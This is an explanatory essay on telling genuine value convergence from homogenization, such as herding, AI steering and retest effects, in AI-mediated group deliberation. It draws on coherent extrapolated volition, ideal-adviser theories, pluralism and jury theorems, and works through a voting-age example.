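# Telling genuine value convergence apart from homogenization in AI-mediated deliberation

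## What convergence is and the ways it can come about

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh arguments and evidence before deciding what they think about a shared question. In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system does part of this work. It may collect opinions, draft proposals, question participants or keep the conversation moving. Participants' views are often closer together by the end. Convergence is any reduction in the spread of people's views, whatever caused it. Because it can have many causes, we can't tell from convergence alone whether participants came to understand their own values better.

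Suppose five people disagree about whether their country should lower the voting age to 16. On a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for), they answer 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. Each then writes a paragraph defending their answer and sends it to an AI mediator, a system that collects a group's opinions and drafts statements meant to win the group's agreement. The five vote on several drafts, and the winning one recommends letting 16-year-olds vote in local elections first, with a review before any further change. They send in criticisms, the mediator revises, and they vote again. When the organizers repeat the original question, the five answer 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, listed in the same order as before.

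The average is still 4.6, but the answers are now much closer together. The standard deviation, a common measure of how far answers lie from their average, falls from about 1.9 to about 0.5. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group. By that measure, the spread falls from 5 points to 1.

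### Five explanations for the same scores

The organizers would presumably like to think that the five weighed reasons. The firmest opponent had assumed that 16-year-olds would copy their parents' votes, but softened after reading an argument in the draft that cast doubt on this. The firmest supporter had never considered how election campaigns would affect schools. On this account, each of them now sees more clearly how the policy affects things they already cared about.

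They may instead have herded, which means adopting a view because others hold it, without using one's own information or reasons. Three of the five began in favour, and every member could infer roughly where the group stood from a draft written to win its agreement, even if the members never met. The two opponents could have moved up towards the majority, and the keenest supporters could have become less keen once they saw that nobody else felt as strongly.

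The mediator's draft may also have produced the agreement. None of the five had proposed starting with local elections. The mediator introduced the idea, and a person who liked it would land at about 4 or 5 on the scale. Steering is the movement of people's views toward a position that the AI's training, prompt or drafts favour, and it can happen even if no designer has an agenda. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a paper on group conversations facilitated by a large language model, describes how ordinary summarizing can steer a group. A summary repeats some proposals and states them more formally, which can push the group in one direction while the facilitator appears neutral.

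Politeness would also produce these numbers. The five know that the exercise is meant to find common ground, and some of them may give the answer they think the organizers want without having changed their views.

The simplest explanation for convergence is that people answered the same question twice. A person's first answer depends partly on mood, haste or a misreading, and an extreme first answer tends to be followed by a milder one. Across a whole population this barely changes the spread, because other people's errors move their second answers outward. But when organizers choose a group because its first answers lay far apart, its members are more likely than most to have given answers more extreme than their usual views. Their second answers will tend to be closer together even if nothing happened in between. Researchers can check for this with a retest control, a comparison group that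 answers the same survey twice without deliberating.

Homogenization is convergence that comes from social pressure, copying or a shared source rather than from weighing reasons. It includes herding and accepting the AI's draft uncritically. It does not include the retest effect, which occurs without people influencing one another.

Real groups will usually show several of these at once, and the boundaries between them are less clear than the list suggests. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished normative influence, the pull of other people's expectations, from informational influence, the acceptance of what others report as evidence about reality. They noted that the two commonly occur together, but that a person can also "say things which one disbelieves" to match the others, or accept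 an opponent's belief as evidence without wishing to agree with the opponent.

Informational influence is harder to classify because it can be either weighing evidence or herding. If one of the five has worked at polling stations and describes how first-time voters behave there, believing her is part of weighing the evidence, but adopting her conclusion because she sounds sure of it is herding. The distinction gets sharper as a question moves from fact towards value. A fourth person learns little about what she herself cares about from the fact that three of the five want younger voters, unless she suspects they have noticed something she missed.

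The social psychologist Herbert Kelman instead distinguished compliance (going along to gain approval), identification (taking on a view because of a relationship with the people who hold it) and internalization (taking it on because it fits one's own values). He wanted to know which changes stay superficial and temporary and which become part of a person's beliefs and values. That suggests asking the five again in a year. Doing so would catch answers given out of politeness, but it might not catch steering, because a view that somebody else planted can last as long as one that a person worked out alone.

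### Signing a statement and changing one's mind

Suppose all five vote for the final text. They now endorse a group statement, a text written to express what the members can jointly accept, but their views may not have converged. A mediator that searches for acceptable wording fits the text to the members' existing views. If it searches well, everyone can sign without anyone's position on the scale having changed.

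In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) take the term "common ground" from linguistics, where it means propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation "without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs". They also warn against pursuing endorsement for its own sake in very large groups, where the easiest text to approve may be short and bland.

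Human mediation has the same feature. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, give the example of environmentalists who agree to "responsible development" because they expect irresponsible development otherwise, though it has not become their first choice. In a harder case from the same paper, gay activists, fundamentalist Christians and other Colorado residents held a series of meetings on HIV policy. They agreed in writing that prevention methods must suit people with a range of moral views. The activists consented to moral education in schools and the fundamentalists to sexually explicit material for the gay community, but each side still objected to the measure it had conceded.

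The Colorado participants came to agree that the other side's values had a legitimate place in the discussion, which Dryzek and Niemeyer call normative meta-consensus. This is arguably a more useful achievement than a fall in the standard deviation. A survey that covers only positions on the policy would not detect it.

### Agreement on facts, policies and values

Dryzek and Niemeyer also distinguish agreement about values, about what a policy will do, and about which policy to adopt. Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through World Heritage rainforest in the far north of Australia. The Pragmatists put the needs of the local community first, believe the road serves them, and want to keep it. The Preservationists put the environment first, believe the road harms it, and want the road closed. The Optimists also put the environment first, while giving some weight to the community,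 but they want to keep the road because they think it will help, for instance because tourism makes more people care about the forest.

In a survey about the road, the Optimists would therefore side with the Pragmatists, whose leading value differs from theirs, and against the Preservationists, whose leading value they share. If evidence of damage convinced the Optimists that they were wrong about tourism, they would switch sides without changing their values.

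The same applies to the five people asked about the voting age. Their answers measure a policy preference, so the spread could narrow because they came to share a belief about how 16-year-olds vote, because they changed how much they care about representing the young, or because they compromised without changing their beliefs or values. Strictly, only a change in what they care about, or in how they rank it, is convergence of values. A shared correction of fact is no lesser achievement, since it can bring each of them closer to what they would want if they knew more, but an observer would be wrong to treat it as convergence of values.

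### What the AI does in the group

In the procedure that Tessler and colleagues discuss, participants in groups of up to five never address one another. A system called the Habermas Machine writes many candidate statements from their opinions, predicts how each participant would rank them, and returns the winner of that simulated election. Tessler and colleagues count the separation as an advantage because it relieves participants of some of the pressure to please one another. It also means that participants learn about the group only from text the machine has written.

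An AI discussion facilitator joins a conversation that people are already having. It may sum up, draw in quieter members or point out what remains unsettled, and it influences the discussion through the points it brings back up.

The private questioner works with one person at a time before the group meets. Li and colleagues built one with instructions to stay neutral and keep each reply to two or three sentences. It helps people state their view, separate what they know from what they assume, and imagine how an opponent would reason. It is not supposed to supply conclusions, but its questions can still lead people toward them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a change of opinion after a session could come from reflection or from "undesirable AI steering".

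A delegate argues in a person's place. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and later enters debates on its own, where it writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed statements and sometimes adds one. The user can correct or withdraw any of this afterwards, but may not have known that the debate was taking place. When delegates agree, their texts have converged, but the people they represent may not have changed their views.

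Some AI systems influence a group without holding any such role. They may take part as ordinary members, or they may rewrite and explain the messages people send each other online. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models the second case.

Researchers differ on how much of the work an AI should do. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour systems that discover agreement among positions people wrote themselves, and argue that a system which generates the consensus statement risks replacing deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply in effect that the drafts are only proposals, which participants can criticize, amend or reject. In the voting-age case the mediator plainly generated something new, but a good compromise is worth considering wherever it came from. What matters is whether the five participants examined the compromise or accepted it simply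 because it was offered.

### Why the cause matters

People want this kind of agreement mainly to justify collective decisions and to set the values that an AI system follows. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) mentions proposals to simulate citizens' assemblies and align powerful AI systems with the outcome. Under an older idea, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on what people would wish for if they knew more and had thought longer. Working out such wishes by standards the people themselves accept is called extrapolation.

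Agreement supports either use only if it reflects what the participants would want on reflection. A person's full-consideration attitude is the one they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. If these attitudes are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 7 for the five people, then deliberation, which took them to 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, moved four of them further from their full-consideration attitudes and left the other in place. If the full-consideration attitudes are instead 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the same scores are a complete success. The spread falls by the same amount in both cases. Some groups ought to end up further apart, because their members had not realized how much their values differ.

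Homogenized views are not necessarily wrong, since people who copy one another can arrive at the view each would have chosen after long thought. But their agreement is poor evidence that they have done so, and a decision-maker who cites it is counting one opinion several times.

Revel and Pénigaud hold that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure that represents it, so AI-assisted judgements can guide a public but should not bind it. If they are right, there is no hidden group answer for a mediator to uncover. This is less of a problem for individuals, since one can ask whether each of the five moved towards or away from their own considered view without assuming that the group has one. Dryzek and Niemeyer observe that the content of a consensus is hard to evaluate without considering how it came about. Threats and manipulation discredit it, while relatively uncoerced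 dialogue counts in its favour. They concede that some critics doubt whether any rules of debate are neutral.

It is hard to tell from a consensus alone how it formed. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) warns that a consensus influenced by AI agents may look, from outside, much like one that formed without them.

### What the different kinds of evidence can observe

Nobody can observe a full-consideration attitude directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence from several fields. Philosophical accounts of extrapolation address which changes a person could accept as corrections and which would replace their values with someone else's. Jury theorems, which are mathematical results about when a majority is likely to be right, help assess how strongly agreement counts as evidence when people's errors are independent and when one source has influenced them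 all. Models of herding use simple rules for copying or averaging opinions to explore what patterns of agreement could arise without fresh reasoning.

Laboratory experiments can vary social pressure while holding the question fixed. Deutsch and Gerard had some participants announce their judgements face to face and others press a button behind a partition, so a difference between the two groups' judgements would point to social pressure. However, the participants were comparing the lengths of lines, a task with a correct answer of a kind that the question of what the voting age should be doesn't have.

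Deliberative polls come closer to real politics. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced briefing material, talks in small groups and answers again, with no instruction to agree. Researchers can also look for *opinion mixing*, the subject of *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which is change in the rank order of people's views. The five people in the example kept their order apart from ties, as conformity or a retest effect would tend to produce. If the firmest opponent had finished at 5 and the firmest supporter at 4, the final set of scores could have been the same, but conformity or a retest effect would explain it less easily.

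In experiments with AI systems, researchers can randomly assign groups to different kinds of help and record when opinions change. Li and colleagues, for example, asked for each person's position before private reflection, after it, and again after the group discussion. Studies of many people who use the same AI compare results across groups. If a hundred separate groups consult one model and nearly all settle on local elections first, a common cause becomes a serious possibility, which researchers would have had no reason to suspect from studying a single group of five.

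## When a change of values counts as extrapolation

A person who comes to value something new may have corrected a mistake, or may simply have become a different person. Philosophers have long tried to separate the two by asking what someone would want if they knew more and had thought harder. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked this about humanity as a whole. He proposed that people should ask an AI far more capable than themselves to act on what they would want under better conditions, wherever they would then agree.

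### Coherent extrapolated volition

The proposal separates a person's decision from their volition. Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him.

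Fred lacks only one fact, but Yudkowsky's full formula covers what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish to be, and "had grown up farther together". Thinking faster includes thinking longer and better. For example, someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might prefer a simple one after another week's thought.

Being closer to the people we wish to be is harder to define. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred and invents the excuse that Steve hurts people. But Fred also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided on it.

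A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists three directions in which to extrapolate one person: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It also explains why an AI couldn't simply predict what people will believe in a thousand years and act on that. By then people might have accidentally damaged their minds while trying to improve them, so their later views deserve deference only if they reach them in the right way.

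Self-control is the most contestable item on the list, because someone has to decide which part of a person should govern the others. Arbital concedes this. Fred's case is persuasive because he already condemns hatred as a reason for killing. If he were proud of his hatred, it would be much less clear that removing it revealed what he wanted.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how reliable an extrapolation is. One of them, spread, is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict it more precisely, your volition about the banana shows spread. Spread in this sense describes variation among one person's possible futures, not variation among the answers of different people in a group.

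Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you wouldn't want a banana if you got it, but you would complain if you didn't. Fred, who wants the diamond, would be muddled if he refused to consider that he might have picked the wrong box, yet was indignant to find it empty.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, the wish would seem obvious in hindsight, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

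In the voting-age example, the firmest opponent had assumed that 16-year-olds would copy their parents' votes. If good evidence to the contrary would soften her view immediately, the change is short-distance. If she would support letting ten-year-olds vote only after years of studying political philosophy, the distance is at least medium, and an observer should be much less confident in claiming that she wants this.

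Yudkowsky thinks that people who help each other should extrapolate each other's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his helper should accept his answer, because people predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone else's good. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a hypothetical AI with a detailed model of Fred's mind. The AI mediators in current experiments know far less about each participant, often only what is in a paragraph or a short interview, so the stricter rule seems right for them. A participant's continued objection to a draft should count for more than a system's prediction that she would eventually approve of it.

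The stricter rule has a drawback, because some moral progress would have appalled the people whose values it grew out of. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, and supposes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Their reaction doesn't show that later generations went wrong. If a person rejects a change now, that limits what others may claim on their behalf, but it can't establish what the person would think after much longer reflection.

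### When influence by other people counts

Yudkowsky rejects extrapolating each person alone, though that might seem the safest way to keep people's views from contaminating one another. He doesn't want to know what people would become if they made all their decisions in a padded cell. People develop through contact with others, and some of that contact makes them kinder. A change of view can therefore count as extrapolation even when another person caused it.

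However, he suggests that people's extrapolated selves might judge some social forces not worth including, such as the pull of trash-talk television. A person's volition should also include only the desires they would want it to include. The opponent would presumably be glad to have learned something from the woman who had worked at polling stations, but if she found that she had merely deferred to the woman's confidence, she might want to undo the change.

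Her approval has to mean more than being content with the view she now holds. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky points out that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason for giving him any. People who have been successfully manipulated also approve of the result, so an organizer will learn little about how participants formed their new opinions by asking whether they are happy with them.

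This is circular. If improvement means whatever an improved self would approve of, we need to know what an improved self is before we can ask what it approves of. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a made-up word, pointing out that you can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. He starts with selves who know more and have thought more, because he can describe them without already knowing what counts as improvement, and lets them refine the idea of wisdom. He accepts that different starting points might lead to different endpoints, each of which looks best by its own standard.

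### More agreement for "do this" than for "don't"

Once the AI has extrapolated many people's volitions, it looks for what Yudkowsky calls coherence. This is strong agreement, without strong opposition, among volitions that have little spread or muddle on the matter in question. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a mild, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

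He also asks for more agreement before the AI makes a specific thing happen than before it prevents one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Steering the future into one narrow outcome relies heavily on the extrapolation being right, whereas ruling one out leaves most others open, and people can still change course if the extrapolation was wrong.

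The five people discussing the voting age might cohere on keeping election campaigns out of classrooms long before they cohere on letting 16-year-olds vote. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, the shared objection needs less support than the shared proposal. But "don't" isn't always the cautious answer, because refusing to lower the voting age also has consequences, and they fall on people who have no vote. Within two days of drafting the essay, Yudkowsky saw a related problem, which is that rules requiring wide agreement can make a bad starting arrangement very hard to leave. He therefore stopped requiring his coherence rules in the AI's initial design and treated them as optional features of a good future society.

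Neither version of the proposal presumes that people will agree about most things. A summary of the idea on the discussion site LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky as explaining that the word "coherent" specifies which parts of a volition the AI should act on, and is not a prediction that the whole will be coherent. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone wants to avoid being turned into paperclips by a rogue AI, but people differ about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the designers should suspect their method.

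In this scheme, the extrapolation comes before the search for agreement and needs its own justification. An organizer who sees a group agree has observed only the last step. Even in the ideal case, people who had grown up "farther together" would not have reached agreement independently, because they would have shaped each other's views.

### Other standards of improvement

Yudkowsky's scheme is one of several ways to decide whether the firmest opponent improved her view when she moved from 2 to 4. Research on deliberative polls supplies the simplest standard, her full-consideration attitude, which by stipulation is the one that best fits her values and interests. If we rescale answers to run from 0 to 1, we can define how appropriate an attitude is for its holder:

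appropriateness = 1 − |actual attitude − full-consideration attitude|

Her move from 2 to 4 becomes a move from 0.17 to 0.5. If her full-consideration attitude is also 0.5, its appropriateness rises from 0.67 to 1. If it is 0, meaning she would be firmly opposed on reflection, the same move lowers appropriateness from 0.83 to 0.5. The formula defines improvement exactly, but nobody can supply a value for the full-consideration attitude. It also works better for policy preferences than for basic values, because it evaluates a preference against values that are taken as given.

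In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and revises either until they fit. She doesn't need unlimited information to do this. Norman Daniels later argued for a wide version, in which she also considers rival principles and background theories, such as theories of how people develop. Suppose the opponent holds that people who are likely to copy a relative shouldn't vote, but doesn't object to adults who vote as their spouses do. She might give up the principle, restrict it to the young for a reason she can defend, or start to worry about adults who copy their spouses. Any of these would make her views fit together better. The method doesn't determine which she must choose, so two careful people could end up with different views.

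Ideal-adviser theories judge what is good for a person by what a better-informed version of them would advise them to want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, introduces them with the example of somebody who wants to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The example makes it seem natural to equate a person's good with whatever they would want if fully informed. The theories appeal to advice instead because a fully informed self can lack wants that the actual person should have. Someone going to the cinema should look up the time of the film, but their fully informed self already knows it and has no wish to look it up. In 1986, Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" from a fully and vividly informed standpoint, free of errors in reasoning. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories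 of Value* (1989), tied value to what we would be disposed to value, meaning desire to desire, when we imagine it as fully as possible. By these accounts, the opponent has improved if she moved toward what her better-informed self would advise.

Jürgen Habermas makes agreement part of the standard. He holds that a norm is valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion where nobody is shut out or coerced and only the better argument carries weight. The opponent's change is an improvement if such an argument persuaded her, but not if she gave way because she was tired, outranked or wanted to be agreeable. Real discussions never fully meet these conditions, so actual agreement can only suggest what people would accept under better ones. Habermas also allows for fair bargaining where people's interests conflict and no single norm serves everybody. A compromise on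 the voting age might therefore be legitimate without showing that anyone's values had converged.

A change can meet one of these standards and fail another. If the opponent drops an assumption she never had evidence for, the change would probably meet all of them. If she stops caring whether voters are well informed because a moving speech made the young people's case vivid, the change might meet Lewis's standard but fail a strict reading of Habermas's.

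The theories also have different purposes. Muehlhauser and crazy88 observe that ideal-adviser theories usually define what is good for a person, so one clear counterexample can refute them, whereas coherent extrapolated volition only has to help an AI find out what people value with reasonable accuracy. Using these ideas to judge a deliberating group is closer to the second purpose, so even an imperfect standard can still be used to identify bad changes.

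The philosopher David Enoch has asked why theories of the first kind should idealize anyone. A reader's comment on Gwern's article *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a person's attitudes create what is good for them, we need a reason to consult the attitudes they would have in an improved condition. One possible reason is that people themselves want to correct their errors. But then the improved self gets its authority from the actual self, and only as much as the actual self would allow.

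### Idealized selves that disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has only one idealized self. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that there may be many. In Muehlhauser and crazy88's summary of his reasons, a person's outlook changes with time, so her informed self at thirty may advise something that her informed self at sixty would oppose. Picking one of these selves looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading one outlook against another.

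Sobel held that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person's ability to judge the next. Someone who spent ten years in a monastery and then ten as a comedian might rate the two lives differently from someone who did the reverse. Sobel considered an adviser who lives every life in turn, forgets each before starting the next, and then recovers all the memories at once. But remembering a life from a changed outlook may be quite unlike having lived it, and recovering so many memories at once might drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to near-perfection might also conclude that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead.

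Norlin (1995) reviewed two further objections from Connie Rosati. A blunt person's adviser needs empathy to understand how her bluntness hurts her friends. But if the person herself has no empathy, she may not care what this more sensitive self recommends, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate cake to please an imaginary self who loves it. Rosati also doubted that a single adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of determined insensitivity, because an adviser changeable enough to do so would have no personality left with which to prefer one to the other.

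Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything about a person's options, and wouldn't apply to an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu (1997) answers a related objection, that informed selves can't tell us what kind of person to become, by counting personal ideals among a person's existing motivations. Fred's adviser would then consider his hope of hating nobody.

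Sobel's argument, as Gwern reconstructs it, also requires that the method for judging lives never err, and perhaps no method could meet that condition. A commenter on the same article points out that we can easily rank a day spent with a good book above a day of being beaten up by angry baboons, even if we can't settle other comparisons. Another suggests that two lives may be incomparable when some well-informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other. That seems sensible, because a standard can rule out clearly bad lives without ranking every pair of decent ones.

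Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose a parliament in which many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, vote and make trades. This gives the versions a procedure for handling their conflicts, and no single adviser has to live every life. A commenter on the article asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when few people think that voting finally settles how to compare one person's good with another's. The objection is strong if the vote is supposed to define the person's good, but weaker if it only gives an AI a workable estimate.

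Dependence on order is the most practical of these worries for a deliberating group. If a mediator's draft puts the case for young voters first and the practical difficulties last, participants may reach a different conclusion than they would have with the order reversed. When the order decides the outcome, we can't say that either conclusion is the one reflection would produce.

### Disagreement that reflection may not remove

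Even if every person had a single well-defined extrapolated view, those views might differ. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that lasting disagreement about religion, morality and the good life is the normal result of people using their reason under free institutions. The evidence on hard questions is complex, people weigh the same considerations differently, their concepts are vague at the edges, and their life experience affects their judgment. Rawls called the result reasonable pluralism, and thought that only oppressive state power could keep a whole society committed to a single outlook on these matters. But he hoped reasonable people could endorse shared political principles, each for their own reasons.

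Nicholas Rescher went further in *Pluralism* (1993), arguing that fully rational people can reach different conclusions because they have different experiences to reason from, and that a society can manage by learning to live with this. Chantal Mouffe objects even to Rawls's more limited hope. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every consensus is a temporary product of power and leaves somebody out, and she wants democratic politics to keep opponents in open, legitimate conflict. She would worry about an AI mediator because it so smoothly finds wording that everyone will sign.

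Yudkowsky's proposal avoids much of this problem because it tells the AI to leave alone whatever people don't agree on. Arbital says that two people's extrapolated volitions may well conflict, but expresses hope that they can still agree on a procedure. Similarly, two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron might both accept experiment as the way to find out. The analogy is weaker for values because no measurement can settle the disagreement, and people can dispute the procedure too. A comment on the same page lists rival ways to divide influence: equally among living people, among all creatures whose wishes an AI could extrapolate, by current power, or with a share for everyone who has ever lived.

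Mouffe is right that a procedure can favour some people while looking neutral, but her view makes it hard to say why a consensus that everyone affected had freely examined would be better than one that a powerful party imposed. Rawls and Rescher pose the more useful challenge. They give a reason to look more closely when people who have disagreed about the good life all their lives come to agree in an afternoon, but no reason to distrust agreement about how 16-year-olds vote, since evidence can settle that.

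### Two inferences that fail

Convergence is hard to interpret because it doesn't guarantee improvement. Suppose Fred's sister has correctly guessed that the diamond is in box B, but switches to box A because Fred sounds so sure. They now agree, but she has moved away from the diamond they both want. The same can happen with values. A man who cares more about animals than his colleagues do may stop raising the subject after some friendly teasing and gradually stop caring, even though he would have been sorry beforehand to know this would happen.

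Agreement among improved people also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky admits that, even after extrapolation, 80% of humanity might agree to deprive the other 20% of their say. He considers this a real possibility that designers couldn't rule out in advance without putting their own judgement above everyone else's.

Improvement doesn't imply convergence either. Two people might both answer 4 on the voting age because neither has thought about it. They then read an accurate report that 16-year-olds vote in large numbers where the law allows it, but know less about the parties than older voters do. One cares most that people affected by a law have a say in it, and moves to 7. The other cares most that voters are well informed, and moves to 2. Neither has misread the report or reasoned badly, and each now holds a view that better fits their own values, but their answers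 are now 5 points apart.

Correcting a mistake brings people together when the mistake was all that divided them. Evidence that the Bloomfield Track harms the rainforest would bring the Optimists into agreement with the Preservationists, but it would also divide the Optimists from the Pragmatists.

Convergence can still be evidence of improvement, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely convergence was under each explanation. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a group's changes are equally likely to have come from social pressure or from weighing reasons. Suppose also that weighing reasons would narrow the group's views half the time, because some groups start too far apart and others too close together, while pressure would narrow them 90% of the time. If the views narrow, the odds of reasons to pressure fall from 1:1 to 5:9, so the probability that reasons drove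 the changes falls from 50% to about 36%.

In other circumstances, the same narrowing of views is evidence that participants weighed reasons rather than gave in to pressure. If a known factual error had pushed them apart at the start, and they could not see each other's answers, weighing reasons might narrow their views nine times in ten and pressure only three times in ten. The probability that reasons were at work would then rise to 75%.

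## What jury theorems say about agreement among people who share a source

Agreement among many people usually seems like better evidence than one person's opinion. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, proved a theorem about when a majority vote deserves this extra trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) reviews his theorem and the many later ones based on it, all named after a jury's choice between guilty and innocent.

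Condorcet's theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Its competence condition requires every voter to have the same probability of being right, and that probability to be above one half. Its independence condition requires the probability that one voter is right to stay the same once we learn whether another is right. If both conditions hold, a larger group (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach the correct decision by majority vote, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

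Suppose a group of n people has to decide whether 16-year-olds mostly vote as their parents do, which the firmest opponent in the voting-age example had assumed. To find how often the majority is right, we add up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

k is the number of people who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If five people are each right 60% of the time, the probability that exactly three are right is 34.6%, that four are right is 25.9%, and that all five are right is 7.8%. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. With 101 such people, it is right about 98% of the time. If each of the 101 were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

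In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that, under the jury theorem's premises, if 100,000 voters were each right 51% of the time, their majority would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. No real electorate is that reliable, so they take this as a sign that the premises are flawed, and they mainly blame the assumption that voters judge independently.

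### Why people who never meet can be wrong together

The independence condition applies to whether people are right, so their opinions can still be correlated. If 16-year-olds do copy their parents, well-informed people will tend to say so, and hearing one say it gives us reason to expect the same from the next. This correlation is harmless because it comes from the truth. Modern versions of the theorem therefore usually require opinions to be independent conditional on the truth, meaning that once we know the right answer, one person's vote doesn't help us predict another's.

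Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007, as the American housing market starts to fall, whether a recession is coming. The government stops the economists from communicating, but they may still all be wrong because they read the same public figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them using the same theories. Bad weather could also impair their judgment by giving them all a headache on the same day. Similarly, the Habermas Machine keeps its participants apart, but they all read statements written by one system.

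Dietrich and List (2004) explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the votes of jurors who share evidence are not independent given the truth. At best, they are independent given that evidence. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror finds this evidence convincing. If you know that the defendant is innocent and hear that the first ten jurors voted to convict, you will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to vote the same way.

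Under this weaker assumption, a larger jury interprets the evidence better but can't improve the evidence itself, so the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose a briefing on young voters supports the right answer 90% of the time, and each reader has a 60% chance of interpreting it as an ideal reader would. A majority of five readers is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 88%, but no number of readers can get above 90%. Even if ten million people all agreed, an observer who began undecided could be at most 90% confident that they were right.

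Holding every shared influence fixed, including the evidence, the theories and the weather, restores independence between votes, provided the voters don't influence one another. But it undermines the competence condition, because in some of the situations we hold fixed, the evidence misleads nearly everybody. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of doctors who must judge whether a woman is pregnant and who have all seen the same false negative test. Each doctor is more likely than not to be wrong, so adding doctors makes a wrong majority more likely. Competence is plausible only if we average over such details instead of holding them fixed, and then independence is no longer plausible. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) had already reached this conclusion.

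To get around this, Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that each problem is either easy or hard. People are right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones. Larger groups then do better as long as most problems are easy, but their accuracy approaches only the proportion of problems that are easy. The improvement with group size also depends on the symmetry between p and 1 − p. Suppose 70% of problems are easy and people get them right 90% of the time, while on the other 30% they are right 45% of the time. One person is right 76.5% of the time. A very large group is right only about 70% of the time, because its majority gets almost every easy problem right and almost every hard one wrong.

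### When the group copies its AI

An AI that many participants consult resembles what jury theorists call an opinion leader, an outside source that doesn't vote but whose judgement voters sometimes copy. Suppose that 51 of the 101 people deciding about young voters copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, while the other 50 judge for themselves and are each right 60% of the time. The 51 who copy the AI are a majority, so the group always reaches the AI's answer and is right 80% of the time, however the other 50 vote. If all 101 judged for themselves with 60% accuracy, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

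Copying nevertheless raised each follower's accuracy from 60% to 80%, and the average accuracy of the 101 people to about 70%. A participant who checked only her own record would have good reason to keep relying on the AI, and would see no sign that the group's decisions had got worse.

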